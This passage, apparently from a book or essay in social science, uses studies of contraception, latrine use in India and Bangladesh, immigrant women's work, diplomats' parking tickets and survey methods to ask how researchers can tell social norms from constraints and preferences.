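In one of Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft's model populations, the average scores are 0.7 for ability, 0.5 for readiness and 0.4 for willingness, and 14.2 percent of people score above 0.5 on all three. Their figures imply that making everyone able would raise this share only to 15.6 percent, while making everyone willing would raise it to 45.5 percent. They compare this population with married women in Niger in 1992 who were able to conceive and not pregnant. About 14 percent of these women used contraception,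 52 percent wanted a child soon, and 34 percent wanted to delay or avoid a pregnancy but used no contraception. The corresponding figures in the model are 14, 50 and 36 percent.

The comparison in Niger supports a shortage of contraceptives as the main obstacle just as well as it supports the conclusion drawn from it, that the main obstacle was unwillingness. Swapping the labels on willingness and ability leaves all three of the model's figures unchanged. The figures describe what women wanted and did at one time, before anyone had removed an obstacle.

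For other African countries, Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft used the reasons given in the late 1980s by women who wanted to delay a pregnancy but used no contraception. In seven of ten countries, more of these women cited a lack of information, access or money than gave reasons classed as unwillingness. In Zimbabwe by 1994, 85 percent gave reasons classed as unwillingness and 9 percent gave reasons classed as inability. Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft suggest that ability usually improves faster than willingness, so objections become the main obstacle late in a transition. However, more than half of the Zimbabwean women classed as unwilling feared for their health, and where they were mistaken about side effects, their fear reflected a lack of information rather than a moral commitment.

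The model also shows why forecasts based on people who already have the means can be wrong. If boat ownership and scruples are unrelated, half the boat owners eat fish, and half the village would too if everyone had a boat. But people without scruples about eating fish have more reason to buy boats. If all 30 boat owners were among the 50 villagers who accept eating fish, every boat owner would eat it, and the newcomer might wrongly expect the whole village to do the same once everyone had a boat.

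### Latrines in rural north India

In 2011, 67 percent of rural Indian households defecated in the open, a practice that spreads disease and kills children. Many poorer countries had much lower rates. *Revealed Preference for Open Defecation* (Coffey, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports on the SQUAT survey (Sanitation Quality, Use, Access and Trends), which was run to find out whether people lacked latrines or did not want to use them. The survey covered 3,235 households in Bihar, Haryana, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh in late 2013 and early 2014.

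Coffey and colleagues sampled in four stages. They first chose 13 districts where rural open defecation had changed at about the same rate as in the state as a whole. Within these they drew villages at random, giving larger villages a greater chance, then drew households at random, and finally chose one person in each household for a private interview. Their decision to collect data on individuals mattered more for the question of use. Most surveys recorded what a household did, but theirs recorded where each member over the age of two usually defecated, which gave them data on almost 23,000 people.

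Among households with a working latrine, 44 percent had at least one member who usually defecated in the open. The average household had seven members, and it counted toward this figure even if only one of them did so. Of all the people in households that owned a latrine, 21 percent defecated in the open, so nearly four in five used the latrine.

Use also depended heavily on who had built the latrine. In households that had received no government help, 16 percent of people defecated outside, compared with 20 percent where the government had given only money and 54 percent where it had built the entire latrine. A third of the latrines built entirely by the government had no regular users.

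Coffey and colleagues estimated what would happen if every household had a latrine. They modelled how latrine use varied with age, sex, wealth, education, caste, religion and district among people who already had government latrines, then applied the result to people without latrines. In the four states other than Haryana, they predicted that 66 percent of new recipients would still defecate in the open if the government built the whole latrine. Open defecation across the whole sample would fall from 70 to 51 percent. If new recipients instead followed the usage rates for all government-supported latrines, it would fall to 44 percent.

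Coffey and colleagues thought these forecasts too optimistic, because households that had accepted and kept a latrine probably wanted one more than households without. The example of the boat owners who have no scruples has the same problem. But the forecasts also assume that new latrines would be as bad as the old ones, so they estimate the effect of building more of the usual government latrines, not the effect of giving everyone a latrine worth using.

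### After the building campaign

In October 2014 the Indian government began the Swachh Bharat Mission, a campaign to end open defecation within five years. For *Changes in Open Defecation in Rural North India*, Gupta, Khalid and colleagues (2019) returned to the same four states in late 2018 and interviewed 1,558 households, including 1,224 from the first survey.

| Four states | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
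| Households that own a latrine | 37% | 71% |
| People who defecate in the open | 70% | 44% |
| People who do so although their household owns a latrine | 23% | 23% |

Gupta and colleagues split the 26-point fall in open defecation into a part due to more people owning latrines and a part due to changes in how owners and non-owners behaved. In both years, people without a latrine were about 74 points more likely to defecate in the open than people with one. Ownership rose by about a third of households, and multiplying that rise by the 74-point gap gives about 25 points. Changes in behaviour within the two groups account for the other point.

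Gupta and colleagues write that their results fit the 2014 projection that over 40 percent of people would defecate in the open even if every household had a latrine. But in 2018, 29 percent of households still had no latrine. Of the 44 percent of people who defecated in the open, roughly 28 percentage points were people without a latrine, and only about 16 were people who had one and did not use it.

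The share of latrine owners who defecate in the open stayed at 23 percent, which also counts against the projection. Nearly half of the owners in 2018 were new. If they had used their latrines as little as the model predicted for people given government latrines, that share would have risen to about 40 percent. Some of the new owners had built their latrines without government help, which explains part of the difference. Still, more people seem to have been defecating in the open because they lacked a latrine than the 2014 survey suggested.

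Officials in the campaign provided latrines but also pressured people to stop defecating in the open. More than half of households knew of people in their village whom officials had stopped from defecating in the open or threatened with fines or the loss of benefits such as food rations. Villages with more of this pressure also had more latrines and less open defecation. The fall of 26 points therefore combines the effects of removing an obstacle to using latrines and adding a penalty for not using them. Some people may also have hidden that they still defecated in the open, for fear of punishment.

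People may not keep using latrines they built under pressure. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of villages in Udaipur, Rajasthan, that officials had declared free of open defecation. In households that had built a latrine mainly because of pressure from officials, 45 percent of members used it, compared with about 80 percent in households that had built one mainly for convenience or because they lacked open land.

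The government declared all of rural India free of open defecation in 2019. But the national health survey of 2019–21 found that 19 percent of all Indian households had no toilet facility, down from 39 percent in 2015–16, according to NDTV. Among rural households it was about one in four, as The Hindu's *Over 25% rural households defecate in the open* reports. The official count of household toilets built in rural India had passed 122 million by September 2026, according to IANS's *Number of village household toilets cross 12.22 crore in Swachh Bharat drive* (2026). That count measures how far the government has removed the obstacle, but not how many people use the toilets.

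### What continued non-use rules out

If a man has a latrine at home and still defecates in the fields, lack of a latrine does not explain his behaviour, but several other explanations remain.

A government latrine removes only part of the obstacle if its pit is too small. The World Health Organization recommends about 60 cubic feet, which lasts a family of six around five years, but half of the pits that the government had dug held 42 cubic feet or less. The median for private latrines was 240.

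The man may also be mistaken about his latrine. In *Culture and the health transition*, Coffey, Gupta and colleagues (2015) carried out 100 long interviews in northern and western India and southern Nepal. Most people wrongly believed that a small pit fills within months. This belief is an informational constraint, which a free latrine does not remove.

Or he may like going outside. In the SQUAT survey, 74 percent of people who defecated in the open despite having a latrine at home said that doing so was pleasant, comfortable or convenient. Many mentioned the morning walk, the fresh air and the chance to look at their fields. On this evidence alone, open defecation would be a preference, and the right response might be a more comfortable latrine.

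Some interviewees also had moral and religious objections. Some Hindus thought that any latrine near the home made the home ritually impure, however clean the latrine was. One high-caste man had refused a free government latrine partly because his house faced a temple to Shiva. Others accepted an expensive latrine with a huge pit but objected to a small one, because somebody would have to empty it. Indian society has long forced this work on Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the Hindu order, whom others treated as "untouchable". Higher-caste Hindus refuse to do it and may lose standing if others see them doing it. Many Dalits now refuse too, because escaping such work is part of their struggle for equality.

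Behaviour fits this account fairly well. Of the 18 Indian families in the interviews who had received government latrines, only eight had a member who used one regularly, and six of those eight had paid to enlarge the pit. In the 2018 survey, people used latrines more when the pits were larger, especially in Hindu households. At every pit size, Hindu latrine owners were more likely than Muslim latrine owners to defecate in the open.

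None of this quite proves that there is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. A man who feels polluted by a latrine near a temple might refuse it even if all his neighbours had one, which would make his rule a moral one, whereas a man who refuses to empty his own pit only because others could see him is following a social norm. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to know what each man expects his neighbours to do and think, and neither survey measured that.

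Coffey and colleagues call the behaviour a "revealed preference", but this also doesn't show whether people cannot or will not change it. They use the phrase in the economist's sense, for whatever lies behind a person's choices, including social pressure, and explicitly say that it need not describe what people like. Some choices in their data may have been made by someone other than the person who acted. A young woman may go outside because her relatives don't want the latrine pit to fill up, or use the latrine because they won't let her leave the house. A latrine in the household is therefore not necessarily an option for her.

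People can also cite cost when their reluctance comes partly from a norm. Among people without a latrine, 78 percent gave its cost as an important reason for defecating in the open. When Coffey and colleagues asked men to price a cheap but usable latrine, the answers averaged more than 21,000 rupees. The simple latrines that nearly ended open defecation in Bangladesh cost the equivalent of about 2,500 rupees. The men were pricing a latrine they would find acceptable, and fear of emptying a pit seems to be much of why it was so expensive. An official who took cost at face value as the reason would subsidize a cheap latrine, which people might not use. But a subsidy large enough for a big pit could get many of them to use a latrine without changing anyone's beliefs about purity.

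Removing a different obstacle for each group of households would help narrow down why people don't use latrines. One group could get large pits, another could get small pits and a machine to empty them, and a third could learn how slowly a small pit fills. If people used latrines once a machine did the emptying, they had objected to emptying pits by hand and to that work's association with caste. If they still refused, it would be more likely that they objected to having any latrine at home or preferred the fields.

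### A trial in Bangladesh

Guiteras, Levinsohn and Mobarak (2015), in *Encouraging sanitation investment in the developing world*, compared several remedies in a randomised trial. The trial covered 380 neighbourhoods and more than 18,000 households in Tanore, a poor rural district in northwest Bangladesh.

Some neighbourhoods received only persuasion. Staff walked with residents to the places where people defecated, explained how faeces get into food, and encouraged everyone to promise publicly, as a group, to improve. Others received the same persuasion and a lottery for vouchers, open to the poorer three-quarters of households. A voucher took 75 percent off the price of latrine parts, cutting the cheapest model from $22 to $5.50. Winners still paid for delivery and installation, so the voucher covered about half the full cost. In a third group, a trained local advised people on where to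 buy a latrine and how to install it. A fourth group received all of these measures, and a control group received none.

The table gives the results about a year later for households poor enough to enter the lottery. The control row shows levels, and the other rows show differences from it in percentage points. Guiteras and colleagues adjusted these differences for how many households had latrines at the start. A household counts as defecating in the open if any adult does so or uses a latrine that empties straight into a field or water.

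| Group | Neighbourhoods | Access to a hygienic latrine | Open defecation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66 | 32% | 40% |
| Persuasion | 49 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| Persuasion and vouchers | 115 | +14.3 | −9.0 |
| Advice on supply | 34 | +3.0 | −2.5 |
| All three | 116 | +14.1 | −9.0 |

Only the groups with vouchers differed from the control group by more than chance could easily explain. Their averages include households that lost the lottery, so the effect on winners was larger. (Without the adjustment, persuasion and vouchers together cut open defecation by 14 points, which is the figure in the paper's summary.)

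Price was evidently an obstacle in Tanore. But the trial doesn't show that persuasion was useless, because no group received vouchers without persuasion. Guiteras and colleagues didn't include such a group because earlier evidence suggested that subsidies without education do little. In the ready, willing and able model, persuasion could have no effect on people who can't afford a latrine and still be necessary once they can. The persuasion was also shorter than usual, with two days of meetings and some follow-up visits, while similar programmes may take five days.

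In Tanore, lower prices increased the use of latrines, while in north India more than half the people with fully government-built latrines still defecated in the open. One likely reason is that most people in Tanore were already willing to use simple latrines, so money was the larger obstacle. Before the trial, 78 percent of households had access to a latrine of some kind, and in rural Bangladesh as a whole only about 5 percent of people defecated in the open. The sample was about 86 percent Muslim, and the caste rules that make emptying a pit degrading in India were much weaker there.

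The two programmes also selected people differently. Bangladeshi families with vouchers chose a model and paid part of the cost, so those who didn't want a latrine could let the voucher lapse. Indian contractors often built latrines for families who had not asked for them. In the SQUAT survey, Indian households that received only money used their latrines almost as much as those that had built theirs without help, so some of the contrast between the countries may come from how governments gave the help.

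The trial also suggests that removing an obstacle can change other influences on behaviour. Households that lost the lottery faced the same prices as before, yet where half of the eligible households won, open defecation among the losers was 8.8 percentage points lower than in the control group. Guiteras and colleagues could not tell whether the losers had learned from their neighbours' latrines, begun to feel that going outside was no longer acceptable, or seen more benefit in a latrine once others had one.

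Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft argue that making contraception available and showing that it is safe can also make people more willing to use it, while a coercive or badly run programme can make them less willing. If the newcomer gave boats to half the families in the village, some of the others might start buying fish. She would not know whether they had always been willing to eat it, or had stopped expecting anyone to object once they saw their neighbours eating it.

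## What happens when people move to a different setting?

An observer can also follow people who move away from the obstacles. Suppose some of the villagers move to a city where every market sells cheap fish and nobody minds who eats it. If they start eating fish, something about the village was stopping them. If they still refuse after years in the city, the reason is probably something about them.

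Economists use migration to study culture. Fernández, in *Women, Work, and Culture*, calls the method an *epidemiological approach*, after medical research that compares migrants with the people around them to separate inherited causes of disease from environmental ones. People of different origins who live in one country face roughly the same laws, wages and prices, so researchers attribute the remaining differences in their behavior to the beliefs and preferences of their places of origin.

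But villagers who move also leave behind the neighbours who would have shunned them, as if the newcomer had given them free boats and privacy at the same time. So the method separates people's surroundings from what they carry with them, such as an internalised taboo or a dislike of fish. This does not quite separate norms from constraints, because a social norm may lapse when a person leaves, unless her relatives come too or she still cares what people at home would say.

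### The daughters of immigrants

Most of this research concerns women's paid work. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) reports that the share of women in the labour force in 2000 ranged from 16.1 percent in Pakistan to 90.5 percent in Burundi. A country's share could be low because women can't find jobs, because they don't want them, or because people think a woman's place is at home.

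The usual analysis estimates an equation of this form:

*H* = α + β*C* + γ*X* + ε

Here *H* is the number of hours a woman works each week, *C* is a measure of culture in the country her family came from, and *X* is her own characteristics, such as age and education. The constant α is the starting level, γ is the effect of her characteristics, and ε is everything the researcher has not measured. The number of interest is β, the difference in weekly hours between two otherwise similar women whose families came from countries one unit apart on *C*.

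Researchers often use the share of women who work in the ancestral country as *C*, the measure of culture. Wages, laws and childcare in that country also affect this share, but a woman born in Chicago to Italian parents doesn't face Italian wages or laws. If the share of Italian women who worked in 1950 helps to predict how many hours she works, the reason is presumably something her parents passed on.

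Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture*, applied this reasoning to US-born women in the 1970 census who had two foreign-born parents. The families came from 25 countries, 17 of them in Europe. For each country, Fernández and Fogli used past figures for women's labour force participation and the average number of children per woman. Women worked more if their families came from countries where more women worked, and had more children if their families came from countries where women had more children. Both patterns remained after Fernández and Fogli controlled for the women's education and their husbands' characteristics.

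*Culture, Intermarriage, and Differentials in Second-Generation Immigrant Women's Labor Supply* (Gevrek, Gevrek and Gupta, 2011) applied the same design to 2001 Canadian census data on 11,345 Canadian-born women from 18 ancestries, each with at least one immigrant parent. *C* was women's labour force participation in the ancestral country divided by men's, which ranged from 0.40 in Lebanon to 0.88 in China. Among women whose parents were both immigrants from the same ethnic group, a rise of one standard deviation in this ratio predicted 0.75 more hours of work per week, about half the difference that a university certificate made. A similar rise in the ancestral country's fertility predicted 0.79 fewer hours.

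The link was weaker for women with only one immigrant parent, and Gevrek and colleagues found no link among women whose families had been in Canada for three generations. One would expect this if parents teach their children how women should live and find that harder when they disagree with each other or with the people around them.

Other people's beliefs may also constrain daughters of immigrants at home. Fernández and Fogli found that wives worked more when their husbands' parents came from countries where more women worked. A husband may sincerely believe that wives belong at home, and if his wife would like a job and he objects, his belief is one of the obstacles she faces.

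### Who leaves

Migrants are rarely a random sample of the people they leave behind, and this can hide a norm completely. Suppose 20 of every 100 women in one country would take a job if they could get one, compared with 60 of every 100 in another, entirely because of beliefs about women's place. Suppose also that women in the first country who want jobs are six times as likely to emigrate as those who don't, perhaps to escape those beliefs. Then 60 percent of the women who emigrate from the first country want to work. If migrants from the second country are typical of the women there, the two groups will behave identically. A researcher would find that β is zero and might conclude that culture doesn't matter.

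Selection can also make a constraint look like a norm. Suppose half the women in both countries want jobs, but the first country has hardly any jobs for women. If most women who leave it are joining husbands abroad, those who don't want a job might be three times as likely to leave as those who do. Then only a quarter of the women who leave will look for work in their new country, compared with half of those from the second country. A researcher would see that women from the country with low participation also work less after they move, and would wrongly infer a norm.

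According to Gevrek and colleagues, Fernández and Fogli argue that unrepresentative migration biases this kind of study towards finding no effect of culture. Their argument holds for the first example but not the second. The reasons for migration vary. Many European countries recruited foreign workers in the 1950s and 1960s, while family reunion and asylum became more important later.

Markowsky (2024), in *Culture, Female Labour Force Participation, and Selective Migration*, collected 160 estimates of the link between immigrant women's work and their ancestral culture, from about 30 studies in economics and sociology. The studies measured work and culture in different units, so Markowsky converted each estimate to a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two things vary together when other factors are held fixed:

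*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *n*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *n* is roughly the number of women in the sample. An estimate with a *t* of 2, which researchers would usually call statistically significant, gives an *r* of only 0.02 in a sample of 10,000 women.

The average, weighted toward precise estimates, was 0.021. It fell to 0.015 without one Dutch study, whose results ranged from −0.2 for the daughters of immigrants to 0.53 for immigrants themselves. By a common guideline in economics, anything below 0.07 is small. Squaring the correlation of 0.021 shows that ancestral culture accounts for about 0.04 percent of the variation in work among otherwise similar women. A woman's ancestry is therefore almost useless for predicting whether she has a job. Differences between group averages can still matter, because individual women's work varies for many other reasons.

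Markowsky attributes the weak result to selective migration. If women who reject restrictive norms are especially likely to leave countries that have them, studies that include more of those countries should find weaker links. Markowsky could check this for 122 estimates from 19 studies, using an international index of gender equality, and found the expected pattern. Allowing for selective migration raised the average correlation to between 0.037 and 0.06.

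This pattern is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. Markowsky compared whole studies, most of which had no data on what individual migrants believed before they left. A study of families from one region may also find a weak correlation because their home countries are similar, even if culture matters as much as elsewhere. Markowsky cites more direct evidence from Docquier and colleagues, who used surveys in the Middle East and North Africa to compare people who hoped to emigrate with people who wanted to stay. In some groups, including the young and single women, those who hoped to leave held more egalitarian views about women.

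Even the higher figures are below 0.07, and another bias works in the opposite direction. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that researchers or journals left some weak and negative results unpublished. Correcting for this alone lowers the average to between 0.010 and 0.014. Culture seems to have some effect on immigrant women's work, but we can't tell from these studies with much confidence how large it is.

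### What else people bring

People also carry constraints with them when they migrate. A woman who attended poor schools as a child has fewer job prospects wherever she lives, and girls may get worse schooling in countries where few women work. Her children can also be disadvantaged if she is less able to help them at school. Economists call skills and knowledge of this kind *human capital*, and researchers can learn little about the quality of a person's education from a census that records only its length in years. Employers may also discriminate against people of some origins, and people with few employed relatives hear about fewer vacancies. Any of these constraints could make women of one ancestry work less in the new country, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a norm.

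Fernández and Fogli consider unmeasured human capital an unlikely explanation for their results. Gevrek and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether the cultural measures predicted women's wages as well as their hours. If the measures reflected differences in skill, women from countries with low participation should earn less per hour, but the study found no such link. The test is useful but not conclusive, because a woman who finds no job has no wage to record. In Markowsky's comparison, studies that controlled for the quality of human capital found correlations that were 0.003 to 0.012 lower, which is a small difference, though the average correlation is also small.

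Comparing brothers and sisters removes some of these problems, because they usually share parents, a neighbourhood and a surname that employers might dislike. If the gap between a sister's and a brother's chances of having a job is wider in families from countries where few women work, poverty or prejudice that affects the whole family can't easily explain the difference. Finseraas and Kotsadam made this comparison in Norway and found that ancestral culture affected employment, but less strongly and less persistently than in comparable American studies, according to *Culture and the Labor Supply of Female Immigrants* (Bredtmann and Otten, 2022).

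Bredtmann and Otten studied 8,189 women in 26 European countries whose families came from 58 other countries. Women who had migrated were more likely to be in the labour force if they came from countries where women's participation was close to men's. This held after accounting for whether the women's parents had worked, so copying their mothers doesn't fully explain it. Among the daughters of immigrants, they found no evidence of a link.

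The results may differ from the American ones partly because the researchers chose their samples differently. Fernández and Fogli studied women with two foreign-born parents, while Bredtmann and Otten also included women with only one, for whom the Canadian study had found a weaker effect. Only 37 percent of the European sample, or about 3,000 women, belonged to the second generation. Europe's welfare states and labour markets also differ from America's, and its immigrants came with different skills.

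Even if the effect does disappear within a generation, the grandmothers may have stayed at home because of a social norm rather than a constraint, and their families may have dropped that norm after settling among people with different expectations. Bredtmann and Otten (2025), in *Natives' Gender Norms and the Labor Market Integration of Female Immigrants*, found that immigrant women work more in regions where native women's participation is closer to men's. Immigrant men show no such pattern, which makes it less likely that the women work more simply because these regions have more jobs for everyone. Bredtmann and Otten also found no sign that immigrant women who wanted to work had chosen to live there, and they conclude that the women adopt local norms.

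A researcher who follows migrants may therefore miss the norms that depend most on other people. She is more likely to detect moral convictions and tastes, which people keep wherever they live.

### Diplomats and parking tickets

Researchers rarely get to study people both before and after they become subject to a legal penalty, but United Nations diplomats in New York gave them that chance. Until late 2002, police could ticket the diplomats' cars, but diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make them pay. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) examines how officials from 149 countries behaved when they faced no legal penalty.

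Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, totalling over $18 million in fines. The most common offence was blocking a loading zone, often someone's driveway or the entrance to a business. In October 2002, the State Department let the city take the diplomatic plates from any vehicle with at least three unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by about 98 percent.

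Fisman and Miguel compared these tickets with an index of how corrupt each country is in the opinion of experts and investors. On the index, zero is average and higher numbers mean more corruption. The table shows unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for a few of the countries.

| Country | Corruption index, 1998 | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
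| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0 | 0 |

The index is a poor guide to some individual countries, such as Kuwait, and its simple correlation with unpaid tickets before enforcement was only about 0.18. But after accounting for the size of each mission, a change from Nigeria's score to Norway's predicted about 80 percent fewer unpaid tickets. Differences in diplomats' ability to pay for a garage don't seem to explain this, because the link held when Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income. It also held for tickets issued at night and well away from the United Nations, when diplomats were unlikely to be parking for work.

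Norwegian and Swedish diplomats had no unpaid parking tickets. Turkish diplomats got many tickets but paid them, though nobody could force them to. A simple economic model of crime predicts instead that everyone will park illegally when it is free and convenient. Something other than legal penalties was restraining these diplomats, and Fisman and Miguel interpret it as a norm against abusing one's position.

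However, they could not observe what diplomats thought others expected of them. A Norwegian who left hundreds of tickets unpaid might have had to answer to her own foreign ministry, so immunity from New York's fines did not necessarily mean immunity from every official penalty. Diplomats from countries that received American economic aid also had about half as many unpaid tickets as otherwise similar diplomats. They may have felt grateful to the United States or worried about offending it, but neither motive is a norm about corruption.

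Diplomats also collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The number grew fastest proportionally among those from the least corrupt countries, who had started with very few. Fisman and Miguel suggest that the diplomats learned they could get away with it. Any norm they had brought with them weakened in a place where others ignored it.

Enforcement made the differences between countries very hard to see. In proportional terms, diplomats from more corrupt countries still had more unpaid tickets than others, but almost everyone now had close to none. An observer who arrived in 2003 would have seen officials from all over the world leaving New York's driveways clear, and might have concluded that they were all equally scrupulous.

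### From constraint to norm

In these studies, a person's norms and her circumstances are separate causes, even when researchers can't tell which is at work. Over a longer period, though, circumstances can produce norms. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that beliefs about women's place began partly with the plough. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal that pulls it. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did, and is hard to combine with looking after a small child. None of this is true of farming with a hoe. So in societies that used ploughs, men tended to work in the fields and women at home, and people came to believe that this arrangement was natural.

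Alesina and colleagues tested whether the belief had lasted longer than the farming. They used ethnographic records to identify which of 1,265 ethnic groups had traditionally used the plough. They matched these groups to a map of the world's languages and population to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors ploughed. Then they estimated an equation much like the one for migrants, with countries in place of individual women and the share with ploughing ancestors in place of *C*.

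Among countries with similar incomes and otherwise similar histories, women's participation in the labour force in 2000 was about 12 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had. The average participation rate across countries was 51 percent. The share of firms with a female owner was about 15 points lower, and the share of parliamentary seats held by women was about 5 points lower. Few people in many of these countries farm now, and running a firm or sitting in parliament doesn't require physical strength.

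Societies that already wanted women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To deal with this possibility, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops the land suited, since people's attitudes can't have changed the soil. Ploughs are more useful for wheat, barley and rye, which need large areas prepared quickly, than for millet and sorghum. Land suited to the first group of crops predicted both the use of the plough and lower participation by women today.

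That method works only if the land affects women's work today only through the plough. Alesina and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this. Land suited to millet and sorghum barely predicted whether a society used the plough, but it strongly predicted higher participation by women today. Something else about such places, or about growing these crops, probably matters too. The theory also can't explain differences within western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors used the plough.

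Institutions, as well as old beliefs, may have helped the pattern last. A society that thinks women belong at home may pass laws that limit their property rights, or build up industries that mainly hire men. To separate the effects of beliefs from those of institutions, Alesina and colleagues studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Those whose ancestors had used the plough held less egalitarian views about women's roles, and the women among them worked less. This supports the idea that families pass the beliefs on, though selective migration and unmeasured human capital can also distort this comparison.

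If Boserup was right, the same behaviour began as a response to a physical constraint and continued as a norm. So finding that a custom has an economic origin does not show that people would give it up if the economy changed. Suppose the fish taboo began centuries ago, when the lake's fish were poisonous. The fish are safe now, but the villagers still think it is wrong to eat them. The newcomer might learn this history and conclude that the taboo was only a safety measure. She would be right about the villagers' ancestors, but today's villagers would be breaking their own rule if they ate the fish.

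Norms can also create constraints. If nobody in the village has fished for generations, nobody builds boats, sells nets or knows how to clean a fish. A villager who stopped believing in the taboo would still find it hard to get fish to eat, just as a woman who rejects her society's view of women's place may still face the laws and industries that it produced. The distinction between a constraint and a norm is therefore most useful for asking what would have to change now for people to act differently.

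## What can be learned by asking people?

The most direct way to find out what would have to change for people to act differently is to ask them. The newcomer could ask each household why nobody eats fish. But the answer "we don't eat fish here" is consistent with every explanation, and a villager may not know her own reasons or may prefer to give a respectable one. Social scientists have therefore developed more specific questions, which are mostly good at detecting norms and less good at telling a preference from a constraint.

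### Asking about other people

Bicchieri's approach begins with three questions. The newcomer first asks a villager whether she thinks eating fish is wrong, which gives the villager's *personal normative belief*. The newcomer then asks how many of the people who matter to the villager eat fish, which gives the villager's empirical expectations, and how many of them think it is wrong, which gives her normative expectations.

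Such questions have to separate moral disapproval from practical advice. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri imagines two women who both say a wife should not commit adultery, one because she thinks adulterers always get caught and the other because adultery betrays a spouse's trust. If adultery became undetectable, only the first might change her mind. A villager who says people shouldn't eat fish may likewise only think the fish are poisonous, but a survey that records only agreement would count this as a moral view.

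The three answers also don't show that expectations affect what anyone does. A villager may know that her neighbours disapprove of eating fish, yet avoid it only because she hates the taste. To test whether expectations matter, Bicchieri uses *vignettes*, which are short stories about an imaginary person. The newcomer might describe a woman called Amina, whose brother has brought her some fish. The story has four versions, which differ in whether Amina's neighbours eat fish and whether they approve of eating it. Each villager hears one version, chosen at random, and says what Amina will do.

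If villagers predict that Amina will eat the fish only when her neighbours both eat it and approve, they are describing a social norm. If the neighbours only need to eat it, the villagers are describing a descriptive norm. If the neighbours make no difference, Amina's choice must depend on something else, such as a moral rule or her own taste. The newcomer could test how much cost matters by adding versions in which Amina has to buy a boat first. People may speak more frankly about Amina than about themselves, but they are still guessing what she would do and may fill in details that the story leaves out.

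### Paying people to agree

People gain nothing by answering questions about norms accurately, so they can be careless or try to look good. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), introduced a way to pay for accuracy. Respondents read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researcher then picks one action at random and pays those who gave it the most common rating. A respondent therefore earns nothing by giving her own opinion unless it is also the most common one. If the respondents share a norm, it should be her best guide to what others will answer.

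Krupka and Weber tried this with 199 people and two versions of a simple game. In the standard version, the first player starts with $10, the other starts with nothing, and the first player decides how much to give. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the first player can give money or take it. Both versions allow the same final divisions. They converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to 1. When the first player ended with $8 and the other with $2, the choice scored −0.44 if it meant giving $2 and −0.67 if it meant taking $3. An equal split scored about 0.9 in both versions.

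They assume that a player values an action *a* according to

*u*(*a*) = *V*(money from *a*) + γ*N*(*a*)

where *V* is the value of the money, *N* is the average rating, and γ is how much the player cares about acting appropriately. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount rate in the earlier formulas.) Suppose each dollar is worth 1 to her and her γ is 2.8. In the standard game, keeping all $10 has a rating of −0.80 and is worth 10 − 2.24 = 7.76, while an equal split is worth 5 + 2.44 = 7.44, so she keeps everything. In the bully game, taking everything has a rating of −0.90 and is worth 7.48, while an equal split is worth 7.60, so she splits the money. Her tastes and the possible payoffs are the same in both games, and only the norm has changed.

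When other students played for real money, more of them split it equally in the bully game, as the ratings predicted. Krupka and Weber estimate that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

The ratings come from people who are not playing, so unlike a log of behaviour, they measure the norm independently of what anyone chose. In experiments where people divide money, researchers had classed most people as strong or moderate altruists. When Carpenter and Robbett (2024) took norms measured this way into account in *Measuring socially appropriate social preferences*, they found that the moderate altruists cared a great deal about acting appropriately and not at all about what other people received, while the strong altruists cared only slightly about the norm. Both groups look generous under this norm, but they might behave very differently in a place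 with another one.

The ratings describe a rule, not how much any one person cares about it, so *Norms Make Preferences Social* adds a separate paid measure of each person's sensitivity to norms. The rule does seem to be shared, since Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, got similar ratings from people dividing money, people receiving it, and people with no stake.

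Under this payment scheme, though, respondents could match one another without reporting a norm, for example by all ticking the leftmost box. *Measuring Social Norms in Economics* (Görges and Nosenzo, 2020) describes an experiment that tested this by adding large smiling faces to some of the ratings. The faces changed the answers only where no clear norm existed. This is reassuring for most uses, but less so for the newcomer, who doesn't yet know whether the village has a norm about fish.

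### Opinions first, then guesses

A third method separates what people think from what they believe others think, which the matching game combines. One group of villagers gives its own opinions about eating fish, without pay. A second group then earns money for correctly guessing the first group's most common answer. The same people can also do both steps. Nobody needs to guess what others will guess, and the newcomer can compare the two sets of answers.

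The first step is the weak point. If villagers hide their real opinions, and the people guessing know that they will, the second step pays the guessers for correctly predicting polite but false answers.

*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 751 Americans, using Krupka and Weber's two games. Every method showed that people think taking is worse than giving. But about half of those in the matching game misunderstood the task at first, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those who just gave their own rating. These personal ratings also showed a gap between taking and giving about twice as large, and best predicted the original players' choices. Paying people made no significant difference.

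This result seems to favour simply asking people what is appropriate. Huffman and colleagues advise caution about extending it to other norms, because few people are embarrassed by their opinion on how to divide $10. When a norm is contested or embarrassing, people have more reason to misreport their views, and their own views are a worse guide to what others think.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Görges and Nosenzo describe research in poor Kenyan villages, where people on average thought it appropriate to share most of one's wealth with other villagers. But their ratings showed two groups. The older, poorer group supported sharing, while the other thought it right to keep and build up what one had. An observer who reported only the average would have wrongly attributed the sharing norm to the second group.

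### What the answers would look like
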